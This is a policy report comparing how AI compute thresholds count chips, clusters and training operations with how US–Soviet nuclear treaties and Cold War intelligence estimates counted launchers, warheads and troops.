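# Counting rules for AI chips and clusters, and whether compute thresholds can be verified

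## What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power ("compute") above which a law or treaty imposes a duty or a ban. Compute thresholds entered regulation in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US companies to notify the government about any AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, but by then similar thresholds had appeared in the European Union's AI Act and in US export controls, and several draft treaties now contain them. All of them depend on a counting rule, the part of the text that defines what one unit is, how much it counts, which units are added together, and when the counting happens.

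Computing power appeals to regulators mostly because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not bind the UN, points out that large-scale AI development needs a great deal of hardware in a few large sites. Unlike data and algorithms, which people can copy freely, hardware has to be manufactured, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

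### From die to data centre

Chip factories print circuits on a disc of silicon and cut the disc into rectangles called dies. A package is the finished device that a customer can buy and install, and it may hold several dies, some for arithmetic and some for memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, already deals with this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule defines a chip's interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with the outside) to exclude traffic between circuits in the same package.

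An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI work, and here the term means one packaged device unless the text states otherwise. The word "mainly" is imprecise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes a spectrum from the general-purpose processors in any computer, through graphics processors (GPUs), to circuits customised for particular algorithms, with no obvious dividing line. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI machines, relied on an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware. Its tests for chips missing from that dataset included whether they supported number formats common in AI training and whether they had been used to train a notable model. These tests work for a historical survey, but a law that required a training record would exclude a new design until someone had trained a notable model on it.

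A server is a computer that holds several AI chips together with ordinary processors and power supplies. Servers built around Nvidia's H100 chip commonly hold eight of them, while Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 holds 72 chips in one rack. Analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it.

A cluster is a set of AI chips connected to work on one task. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that provides their space, electricity and cooling. One data centre can house several clusters, and with fast enough links one cluster can span several buildings, so a rule that counts per data centre can give a different total from one that counts per cluster.

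### Work done and capacity

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the number of arithmetic operations performed. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, especially when a writer makes FLOP plural by adding an "s". Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends "FLOP" for the quantity and "FLOP/s" for performance. He also recommends that legislators just write "operations", since future training may rely on other kinds of arithmetic.

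The two quantities are linked by time:

operations performed = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the capacity of 16 H100 chips at 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, or 989 trillion per chip. At that peak speed, 16 chips would take about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 16,000 chips would take a little over a week. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 16,000 chips would take about 18 days.

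A chip's peak speed also depends on the length of the numbers it processes, because most AI chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. US export law therefore scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, according to the draft treaty's figures. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips that a rule counts together.

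### Thresholds on chips, clusters and training

Thresholds on chips held or shipped count hardware regardless of how it is used. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies one in its final rule on chips of the Nvidia H200 class, in effect since 15 January 2026. To have a licence application for China or Macau reviewed case by case rather than under a presumption of denial, an exporter must show that the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exported to those destinations will be at most half of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use.

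Other thresholds apply to a cluster's capacity, meaning what a set of connected chips could do at any one time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an example. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau has required licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that give companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. This interim final rule is already binding, although the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

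A training threshold counts the computation used to train one model. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and in force, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Executive Order 14110 set two reporting thresholds that are easy to confuse. One was for the total operations used to train a model, set at 10^26. The other was for a cluster's computing speed, set at 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking. Running at full speed, a cluster at the second threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, but it would have been reportable even if it had never trained a model.

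Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them, none of which has legal force. Four focus on verification and don't specify thresholds. The other four would ban training above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Two of those would also ban capacity above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s by the draft treaty's per-chip figure. Licensing or monitoring would start much lower, at 16 H100s in one proposal and the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000 in two others. A counting rule will seldom change a total a thousandfold, but a twofold change is enough to determine whether the law applies to a holder near the threshold.

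### Four decisions in a counting rule

Suppose a city requires every firm with more than 50 vehicles to file a yearly report on exhaust fumes. One delivery firm owns 40 vans and six lorries, and each lorry pulls a trailer.

The count depends first on the unit. The firm has 46 vehicles and owes no report if a trailer is part of its lorry, but it has 52 if a trailer is a separate vehicle. The city might also give lorries more weight because they burn more fuel than vans, and if it treats each lorry as three vans, the total is 58. The rule must also settle whose vehicles are counted together. A sister company with 15 vans shares the yard, and the two firms jointly have 61 vehicles. The date matters too, because the firm hires ten extra vans every December. An inspector would find 56 vehicles at Christmas and 46 in June. The firm has told the truth in every case, and whether it crosses the threshold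 depends on how the drafters defined the unit, weights, boundary and date.

The unit for counting AI hardware might be a die, a package or a server. The choice matters because when manufacturers change the number of dies per package or packages per server, the count can change even if the total computing power does not.

Rules usually handle differences between chips by weighting them. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025, set caps for most countries in computing power instead of chip numbers "to account for differences in individual chips", according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The cap was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, close to 50,000 H100s. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The reasoning still holds, because a cap on chip numbers allows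 more computing power with each faster generation. Weighting can also account for memory. The draft treaty covers any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory (1,280 gigabytes).

The January 2026 rule compares exports of a product with domestic shipments of the same product. When an application covers a single model, every chip on both sides has the same TPP, so weighting by TPP has no effect and the test only compares the number of chips.

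Hardware can be grouped for counting by who owns it, which building or site it is in, or how it is networked. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted hardware on a contiguous campus as one machine. The draft treaty uses a wider definition, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and its examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The November 2026 rule counts separate sites together if operators have linked them to work as a pool.

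The rules also differ in timing. The January 2026 rule counts domestic shipments from the day the product first went to commercial customers in the United States until the day of the licence application, so the permitted quantity of exports rises as domestic sales accumulate. The November 2026 rule can apply again after delivery if a data centre later changes whom it serves. The drafter of a rule based on a static count of chips in a hall would have to decide whether chips in storage or under repair count towards the total, and whether the figure is a peak, an average or a snapshot.

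Training thresholds need the same decisions, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard exists for what "training compute" includes. Two developers could therefore run identical computations and report different totals in good faith. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later refinement. The EU counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and synthetic data generation. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed, would instead have treated a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

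### Clarity, checking and danger

People often confuse three questions about a compute threshold: whether the rule is clear, whether anyone can check the count, and whether the quantity counted tracks the danger. The answers can differ for the same rule.

A rule is clear if its wording leads two competent people with all the facts to the same total. The delivery firm's 46 and 52 come from an unclear rule, and inspection would not reconcile them. The November 2026 rule also leaves some of the counting method open to interpretation. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to assess whether the Bureau might add them together, and they list the method of adding among the main subjects on which industry should comment.

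An inspector may be unable to verify even a clear limit on the operations a company performs in a year, because compliance depends on what the chips did when nobody was watching. Chips in a known location are easier to check because they stay there and can be inspected. Parts of the same rule can also differ in how easy they are to check. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips in each shipment, or a sample of them, against the declared specifications. The applicant provides the figures for domestic shipments, and the Bureau undertakes to confirm them by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

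The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, its location, and its allocation between training and use among the things outsiders could verify today or soon. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and that between rival states the equipment would have to resist tampering. The expert estimates it collected differ on whether verification devices built into the hardware could do this between states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

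Even an accurate count may not track danger. Under the city's rule, a firm with 60 new electric vans must report its fumes while a firm with 45 old diesels need not, however accurately the vehicles are counted. Heim supports training thresholds because more training compute goes with more capable models, developers know the figure in advance, and cutting compute to escape a rule generally makes the model less capable too. There are also strong objections. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, and research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that this gain is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Fine-tuning can add capability with little extra computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it problematic to assume that a fixed threshold will keep separating risky systems from the rest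 as the field advances.

Both Heim and the law journal article conclude that a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, not serve as a verdict on the model. A loose proxy does limited harm when scrutiny follows, but more when crossing the threshold brings a ban, as several of the treaty proposals intend. The dispute over the proxy has a large literature of its own. The rest of this report takes up the other two questions: how to write a counting rule that gives one answer, and how far an outsider can confirm that answer.

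## How nuclear treaties chose what to count

Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 until February 2026, with some gaps. The negotiators had to settle a unit, weights, a boundary and a date, just as the drafters of a compute threshold do. Each side most wanted to limit the number of nuclear warheads the other could fire at it, but that was also the hardest number to check. A warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from heat as it falls back into the atmosphere, and one missile can carry several under its nose. Satellites can photograph a missile's silo, but they can't count the re-entry vehicles inside. So the negotiators counted things the other side could see and wrote rules for converting those counts into numbers of warheads.

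### SALT: counting launchers

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Silos take months to dig and submarines have to leave their building halls, so each side could check the other from space, and neither had to admit inspectors. The agreement did not limit warheads or bombers.

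The freeze on launchers did not limit warheads. The United States had begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each strike a separate target, and the Soviet Union followed. Both countries added thousands of warheads in the 1970s without breaking the freeze.

SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, counted bombers as well and set separate, lower ceilings for missiles with multiple warheads. Neither side could tell from above which missiles had them, but each could watch the other's flight tests with radar and listen to the signals that the missiles sent back. The negotiators therefore counted by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. The rule relied on militaries being unlikely to trust a weapon they had never tested. SALT II still set no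 ceiling on the total number of warheads. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

### START I: a fixed number for each type

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, known as START I, did limit warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 of them on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Even so, nobody counted warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report for the US Congress, describes the method. Each party counted the other's launchers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and assumed that every missile carried the number of warheads listed for its type in a shared database:

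counted warheads = launchers of each type × number listed for that type, added up over all types

An attribution rule assigns a fixed number to each item of a type, whatever the item actually carries. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, gives the example of the Trident D-5, an American submarine missile that counted as eight warheads, so a submarine with 24 tubes for it counted as 192. Inspectors could look at individual missiles only to confirm that they carried no more than the listed number. Total processing performance, the US score for AI chips, is also assigned by an attribution rule, since every chip of a model gets the same score whether it is running or idle.

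For most types, the listed number was the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which the owner had tested the missile. Under Article III of the treaty, reproduced online in Equipo Nizkor's *START I*, each manoeuvre for releasing a re-entry vehicle during a test counted as a release, even if the missile did not let one go. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count if they looked different from those for releasing re-entry vehicles.

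For new types, the tested maximum alone would have been a weak basis, because a country could test a large missile with only two or three re-entry vehicles and leave room for more. The negotiators therefore added a minimum based on throw-weight, the weight that a missile can send towards its targets:

minimum number = 40 per cent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

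Suppose a hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, and dividing by 150 gives 5.3, so the minimum count is five. The missile would count as five if its owner had tested it with three re-entry vehicles, and as seven if the owner had tested it with seven. Flight tests supplied the evidence for such figures, and the parties agreed, with limited exceptions, not to encrypt the data their missiles transmitted during tests.

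The treaty was just as specific about units and dates. When a country stored and moved a missile in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile. A land-based missile began to count when it left the factory, and a submarine's tubes began to count when the submarine entered the water. A silo counted once workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A satellite has a fair chance of detecting most of these events, and the twelve-month limit restricted how long slow construction could keep a silo out of the total.

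Some Soviet missiles travelled on trucks or trains, which made them hard to count from space. American inspectors counted them at the factory instead. The assembly plant at Votkinsk was fenced, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to use a single gate, which had scales and measuring devices to check what was inside. One inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

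START I also dealt with weapons that looked alike. If one bomber of a type could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the treaty counted every bomber of that type as able to carry them. A country could exclude bombers without the necessary equipment only if it made them visibly different, so the other side could tell them apart.

### Fewer warheads than the treaty counted

START I's fixed warhead numbers became inaccurate as missiles came to carry fewer warheads. In the treaty's last exchange of data, in July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under the counting rule but, according to Pifer, actually deployed about 2,200. Russia had almost 3,900 under the rule, while most analysts put the real number at 2,600 to 2,700. By these estimates, the rule overstated the American total by a factor of about 2.7 and the Russian total by a factor of about 1.5. It counted the American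 force as about 50 percent larger than the Russian one, although the estimates suggest it was smaller.

The treaty let a country partly correct the count by lowering the numbers for certain existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all, under conditions that kept the change verifiable. For example, land-based missiles of the same type could not share a base if they had different warhead numbers. If a country took more than two warheads off each missile of a type, it generally had to destroy and replace the platforms that held the re-entry vehicles. The United States removed more warheads than these provisions covered, and the extra warheads it removed were still counted.

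Empty launchers added to the error. START I treated nearly every launcher as "considered to contain" a missile until its owner destroyed the launcher by the prescribed method. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples. Silos for the Peacekeeper missile still counted as deployed launchers after the United States had retired the missile. Four submarines converted to carry conventional cruise missiles still counted as having 96 tubes for nuclear missiles between them. The Congressional Research Service gives eight warheads per missile for these submarines, which makes 768 counted warheads that did not exist. In some storage bunkers, one missile counted as deployed and the missile next to it did not, because the number of "deployed" missiles had to match the number of tubes.

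Still, the over-count did no harm to a side that only wanted to know that its rival was below the limit. Counting launchers gave an upper bound on deployed missile warheads and required little access to the missiles. An attribution rule becomes a poor measure when owners have good reasons to fill their launchers only partly, as both countries did after the Cold War.

### New START: counting what each missile carries

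The two countries next tried a limit with no counting rule. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but didn't define them, and each government used its own definition. The United States included bombs and cruise missiles stored at its bomber bases. Russia left out bomber weapons because they were not on the bombers. The treaty required the two governments to report their totals only once, on the day it was due to end.

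New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, restored detailed definitions but changed what they counted. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A launcher now counted as deployed only if it contained a missile. When a crew removed a submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, the missiles stopped counting toward the 700 limit, but the empty tubes still counted toward the 800 limit. The 800 limit restricted how quickly a country could expand its deployed force by loading empty launchers.

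For warheads on missiles, New START used an actual-load rule, which counts what each item actually carries and needs inspection to confirm it. The count could differ between missiles and change over time. Between March and September 2020, the United States reported an increase of 20 deployed launchers and 84 deployed warheads, which the Congressional Research Service thinks was probably one submarine returning from maintenance. If so, its missiles carried about four warheads each. Under START I, the total would not have changed, because the submarine's tubes would have counted as full throughout, at eight warheads each.

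Inspectors checked a sample of the force rather than counting all of it. Each government declared its total every six months and could inspect up to ten of the other's operational bases a year at short notice. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts gave them a list of the number of warheads on each missile there. The inspectors chose one missile only after receiving the list, then counted its re-entry vehicles and checked that the number matched. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

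This procedure deters cheating because the host can't know which missile the inspectors will choose. The more widespread the cheating, the more likely they are to find it. Suppose a country put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side used all ten of its yearly inspections on missiles chosen at random from the whole force. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Small violations could easily go unnoticed, but they would also add few warheads.

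The actual-load rule required much more paperwork than START I's fixed numbers. Each side had to notify the other whenever it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one, and the two governments tracked every missile in the database by its identifying number. By April 2020 they had exchanged 19,852 notifications of all kinds.

New START counted conventional warheads on long-range missiles as if they were nuclear. The United States was considering such warheads for some of its missiles, and Pifer explains that telling the two kinds apart would have required far more intrusive inspections. Since the United States expected to deploy very few conventional warheads, counting them would have used up little of its warhead limit.

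### One warhead per bomber

Bombers had received special treatment since START I. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads under that treaty, although it could carry up to 20. Its Soviet counterpart counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These figures applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft, and each additional bomber counted as the number of warheads it was equipped to carry. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could hold 16 or more weapons.

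These are discount rules, which deliberately count an item below its capacity. They discount bombers because American negotiators regarded them as less dangerous to stability than missiles. Bombers take hours to arrive, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences.

New START went further and counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead. In 2010, before the treaty was signed, Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, including weapons stored at bomber bases. Under the new rule, the same force would count as about 1,650. Missile warheads are the same in both totals, so the difference of 450 is the number of weapons at the bomber bases minus the number of bombers. For Russia, he estimated 2,600 warheads, which would count as 1,740, a difference of 860. At the Russian base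 at Engels, near Saratov, 36 bombers would count as 36 weapons even though the base might hold hundreds.

Kristensen called this a "fake" counting rule. He pointed out that a country could use the room it gained under the limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles, because New START had no separate limits for different kinds of weapon. The rule also removed an incentive to keep weapons away from bomber bases. The United States had moved many bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage so that they would not count under the Moscow Treaty, but their location no longer affected the count under New START.

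The United States wanted to count the real weapons, according to officials whom Kristensen cites, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers at bomber bases. Supporters of the treaty did not dispute the refusal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) offers several possible reasons for it. Russia may not have wanted inspectors at the bases, or it may have wanted to keep leaving stored bomber weapons out of the total, as it had under the Moscow Treaty.

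The Center nevertheless defended the rule. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector who looked inside one would have found none, and counting each bomber as one warhead was too high if "deployed" meant loaded. Satellites could still count the bombers, and the United States had learned much about what Russian ones could carry during 15 years of START I. The Center also repeated the argument that bombers are slow and recallable, and it doubted that either side would gain a strategic advantage. It later added that if either side did, it would be the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers.

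Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "deployed". If the word covers only weapons on aircraft, the rule counts slightly too many, but if it also covers weapons in a bunker beside the runway, the rule misses hundreds. The defence still doesn't justify counting one warhead per bomber rather than some other number. Kristensen asked why negotiators who needed an arbitrary figure had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, which he called a medium load. Either would have been just as easy to check, since both sides could count aircraft, and would have brought the total closer to the number of weapons at the bases. The figure of one is better understood as a political compromise that produced a precise and checkable count of aircraft.

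A hypothetical American force shows how much the rules differ. Suppose it has one submarine with 24 missile tubes. Twenty tubes hold Trident D-5 missiles with four warheads each, and four are empty. The force also has ten bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, with 150 weapons stored in a bunker at their base.

| Rule | Submarine | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 24 | 10 | 34 launchers and bombers |
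| START I | 192 | 100 | 292 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, US definition | 80 | 150 | 230 warheads |
| Moscow Treaty, Russian definition | 80 | 0 | 80 warheads |
| New START | 80 | 10 | 90 warheads |

The force has 230 warheads in all. A limit of 100 would permit it under two of these rules and forbid it under two others.

### Settling disputed definitions

No definition covers every weapon a country might later build, so the treaties set up joint commissions in which officials from both sides met in private. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972, soon had to consider what counted as a launcher. In 1973 the United States noticed Soviet silos of a new design, which would have broken the freeze if they were meant for missiles. The Soviet side replied that they were launch-control posts. After several years of discussion and a review of its own intelligence, the United States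 accepted the explanation and closed the matter in 1977.

START I gave its commission specific questions to settle, including whether the 40 per cent rule should apply to a new missile whose front section had a fundamentally new design. Until the commission decided, the missile would count as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles tested on it, and neither side could introduce more than two such types. The missile would therefore be counted however long the disagreement lasted. Drafters of a rule for AI chips will need a similar provision, because new designs will reach the market faster than governments can agree on how to score them.

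Critics of New START pointed to an apparent gap in its definition of a mobile launcher, which referred to the "self-propelled device" on which the launching mechanism stood. A railway wagon, unlike a truck, is not self-propelled. Others answered that the treaty's broader definition of a missile launcher would cover a launcher on a wagon anyway. The question was hypothetical because Russia had retired its last rail-based missiles. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year, could have changed the wording without a formal amendment, provided the change did not affect the parties' substantive rights.

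The commission worked well for inspection procedures. Its members agreed, for example, on equipment to detect tampering and on an additional measuring device for inspections at submarine bases. But it could not impose an answer when the two governments disagreed. Either government could ask whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty, but the other did not have to accept its view. Russia's ratification law called for agreement on how to count a new weapon before anyone deployed it, whereas the United States held that it could deploy first.

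The commission did not resolve one dispute. To meet the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, the United States disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to conventional use. In September 2017 it reported exactly 800. Counting the 56 disabled tubes alone would have raised the total to 856. Russia objected that it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. The treaty entitled Russia to a demonstration but not a veto, and Russia was still dissatisfied when the two countries extended the treaty in 2021.

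### After New START

New START's warhead count depended on inspections and lost much of its value when they stopped. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its implementation of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. US officials then had to rely on their own intelligence. They could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

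New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreed count has replaced it. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the main limits for one more year, though without verification, and the United States never formally replied. On the day of expiry President Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead. *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) mentions a press report from that day of an understanding that both sides would act in good faith for six months while they discussed an update. In August, when the six months were over, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described the two countries as living without arms control and cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way.

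Trump also wants China in any new agreement. Beijing has resisted, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The points of their declaration reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks* include no warhead limit or counting rule.

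## How definitions and unverifiable inputs shaped intelligence estimates

After inspections under New START stopped, American officials had to estimate Russia's warheads from outside, as they had estimated most Soviet forces during the Cold War. Such estimates depend on a definition of what to count and on inputs, the quantities that analysts can't observe and have to assume, such as the number of men in a barracks. Better intelligence can correct the inputs, but it can't settle a question of definition, such as whether a part-time village guard counts as a soldier.

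### Three counts of the forces in Europe

In late 1988, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were preparing for talks on non-nuclear forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO published a count of both alliances' forces in November. The Pact replied in January 1989 with its own count, its first detailed figures. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) had already printed a third count in its yearbook. The figures below come from two Los Angeles Times articles, *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* and *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

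| | NATO's forces: NATO count | Pact count | IISS count | Pact's forces: NATO count | Pact count | IISS count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 2,213,593 | 3,660,230 | 2,340,000 | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 2,143,000 |
| Tanks | 16,424 | 30,690 | 22,200 | 51,500 | 59,470 | 53,000 |
| Artillery | 14,458 | 57,060 | – | 43,400 | 71,560 | – |
| Anti-tank weapons | 18,240 | 18,070 | – | 44,200 | 11,465 | – |
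| Helicopters | 2,419 | 5,270 | – | 3,700 | 2,785 | – |

NATO's member governments supplied the count of its own tanks, so NATO did not have to estimate it, but the Warsaw Pact's figure for NATO tanks was 87 percent higher. Much of that gap probably comes from definitions. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact included lighter ones that Western armies put in another category. NATO also left stored land weapons out of both sides' totals, saying it couldn't count the ones the Pact held. *We Say/They Say* (Nash, 1989), a chart of the rival figures, lists stored equipment among the differences in counting procedure.

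NATO counted artillery guns of 100 millimetres and above, while the Warsaw Pact counted those of 75 millimetres and above. NATO owned far more guns between those sizes, so the lower cut-off helped to quadruple its total, while the Pact's total rose by about 65 percent.

The personnel figures differ mainly because the Pact included sailors and airmen and NATO did not. NATO had about twice as many naval personnel as the Pact in and around Europe. The Pact's defence ministers argued that armies, air forces and navies support one another, so only a count of all of them shows the real balance. American officials answered that navies would play only a peripheral role in a war in Central Europe. They also complained that the Pact had counted US units with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. Either definition is defensible,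 depending on whether the question is about a land attack on West Germany or a long war that needs supplies from across the Atlantic. Each also suited the alliance that chose it, since NATO's count gave the Pact 40 percent more personnel and the Pact's count gave NATO 2 percent more.

Some of the gaps look like real disagreement about what each side had. The two alliances agreed to within 1 percent on NATO's anti-tank weapons, but NATO's figure for the Pact's anti-tank weapons was almost four times the Pact's own figure. A broader definition would normally raise both alliances' totals, so either NATO had included a kind of weapon that only the Pact owned in large numbers, or the two sides disagreed about what the Pact had. For helicopters, each alliance's figure for the other was higher than the other's own figure.

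The IISS counted almost 950,000 fewer Warsaw Pact personnel than NATO did, and its figures gave NATO the larger force, whereas NATO's gave the Pact the larger one. NATO's report acknowledged that counting rules and definitions could produce discrepancies with figures already published in the West, but readers can't test that without a list of the units in each total. The tank figures are more useful because all three counts gave the Pact roughly two to three times as many tanks as NATO, so changing the definition affected the size of the Pact's lead but not which side was ahead.

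### Reclassified troops and the Vienna talks

Negotiators had already worked on such problems for 15 years in the earlier talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and concerned troops in Central Europe. On the eastern side, they covered East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

That December, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) revised their figures for the talks. *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973) raised the Pact's total from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000. In the same table, East Germany's ground forces fell from 100,000 to 90,400 because the analysts had decided to count anti-aircraft missile crews and other ground-based air-defence troops as part of the air force, although they had no evidence that any soldier had left.

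The analysts classified air-defence personnel differently from country to country. East Germany had a single command for its air force and air defence, so they counted all 22,100 of its air-defence personnel as air force. Poland and Czechoslovakia had separate air-defence commands, so they assigned 41,600 people to the ground forces and 29,300 to the air forces. They called this division arbitrary and admitted that good intelligence did not support most of it.

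They also drew up an alternative table that counted air defence separately, which lowered the figure for the Pact's ground forces from 927,000 to 886,000 without changing the grand total. The choice of categories mattered because the West wanted equal ceilings on ground troops. The CIA and DIA noted that Pact negotiators had not objected to the existing categories, perhaps because these tended to undercount their own side.

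By the mid-1980s both sides had accepted a ceiling of 900,000 troops each, including at most 700,000 in ground forces. They couldn't agree on how many troops the Pact already had. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, a study by a US Air Force officer, gives the two sets of figures:

| Pact troops in the area | Ground forces | Air forces | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western estimate | 962,000 | 200,000 | 1,162,000 |
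| Eastern figure | 805,000 | 182,300 | 987,300 |
| Gap | 157,000 | 17,700 | 174,700 |

The starting figure determined how many troops would have to leave. To reach 900,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw 262,000 by the Western count but only 87,300 by its own. If the Western estimate was right, withdrawing 87,300 would have left almost 1,075,000.

About 80,000 of the difference were Polish troops, whom the Pact did not regard as active combat forces. Negotiators could in principle have settled that dispute by defining the term in the treaty. Smaller gaps over East German and Czechoslovak troops may have come from definitions or from ordinary error. Western governments worried most about roughly 50,000 Soviet troops, equivalent to more than four divisions, that the Pact had not accounted for.

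Even that gap is hard to interpret. In 1973 the CIA and DIA claimed to know the number of Soviet troops in the area only to within 10 percent, or about 52,000. Western intelligence may have improved by the time of the dispute, but with the earlier margin of error, an honest Soviet figure could have differed from the Western estimate by that much. Without inspections, neither side could show whether the troops existed. The East called the dispute artificial and proposed first withdrawing 20,000 Soviet and 13,000 American troops without settling it. Bowman objected that this would leave the eventual size of the Pact's cuts undetermined.

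The talks ended without a treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that by early 1989 NATO was putting less weight on an agreed starting count and more on limits for each category and ways to verify them. If a treaty limits what may remain and lets inspectors check it, the parties don't need an agreed starting figure, though they still have to agree on whom to count.

### Militia in the Viet Cong total

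In 1967 the CIA and the US military command in Saigon (MACV), under General William Westmoreland, disagreed by more than 130,000 about the size of the enemy in South Vietnam. The enemy consisted of North Vietnamese army units and the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents in the South. Besides regular troops, they included support staff, guerrillas, political organisers and a large body of mostly part-time "irregulars", such as village self-defence militia.

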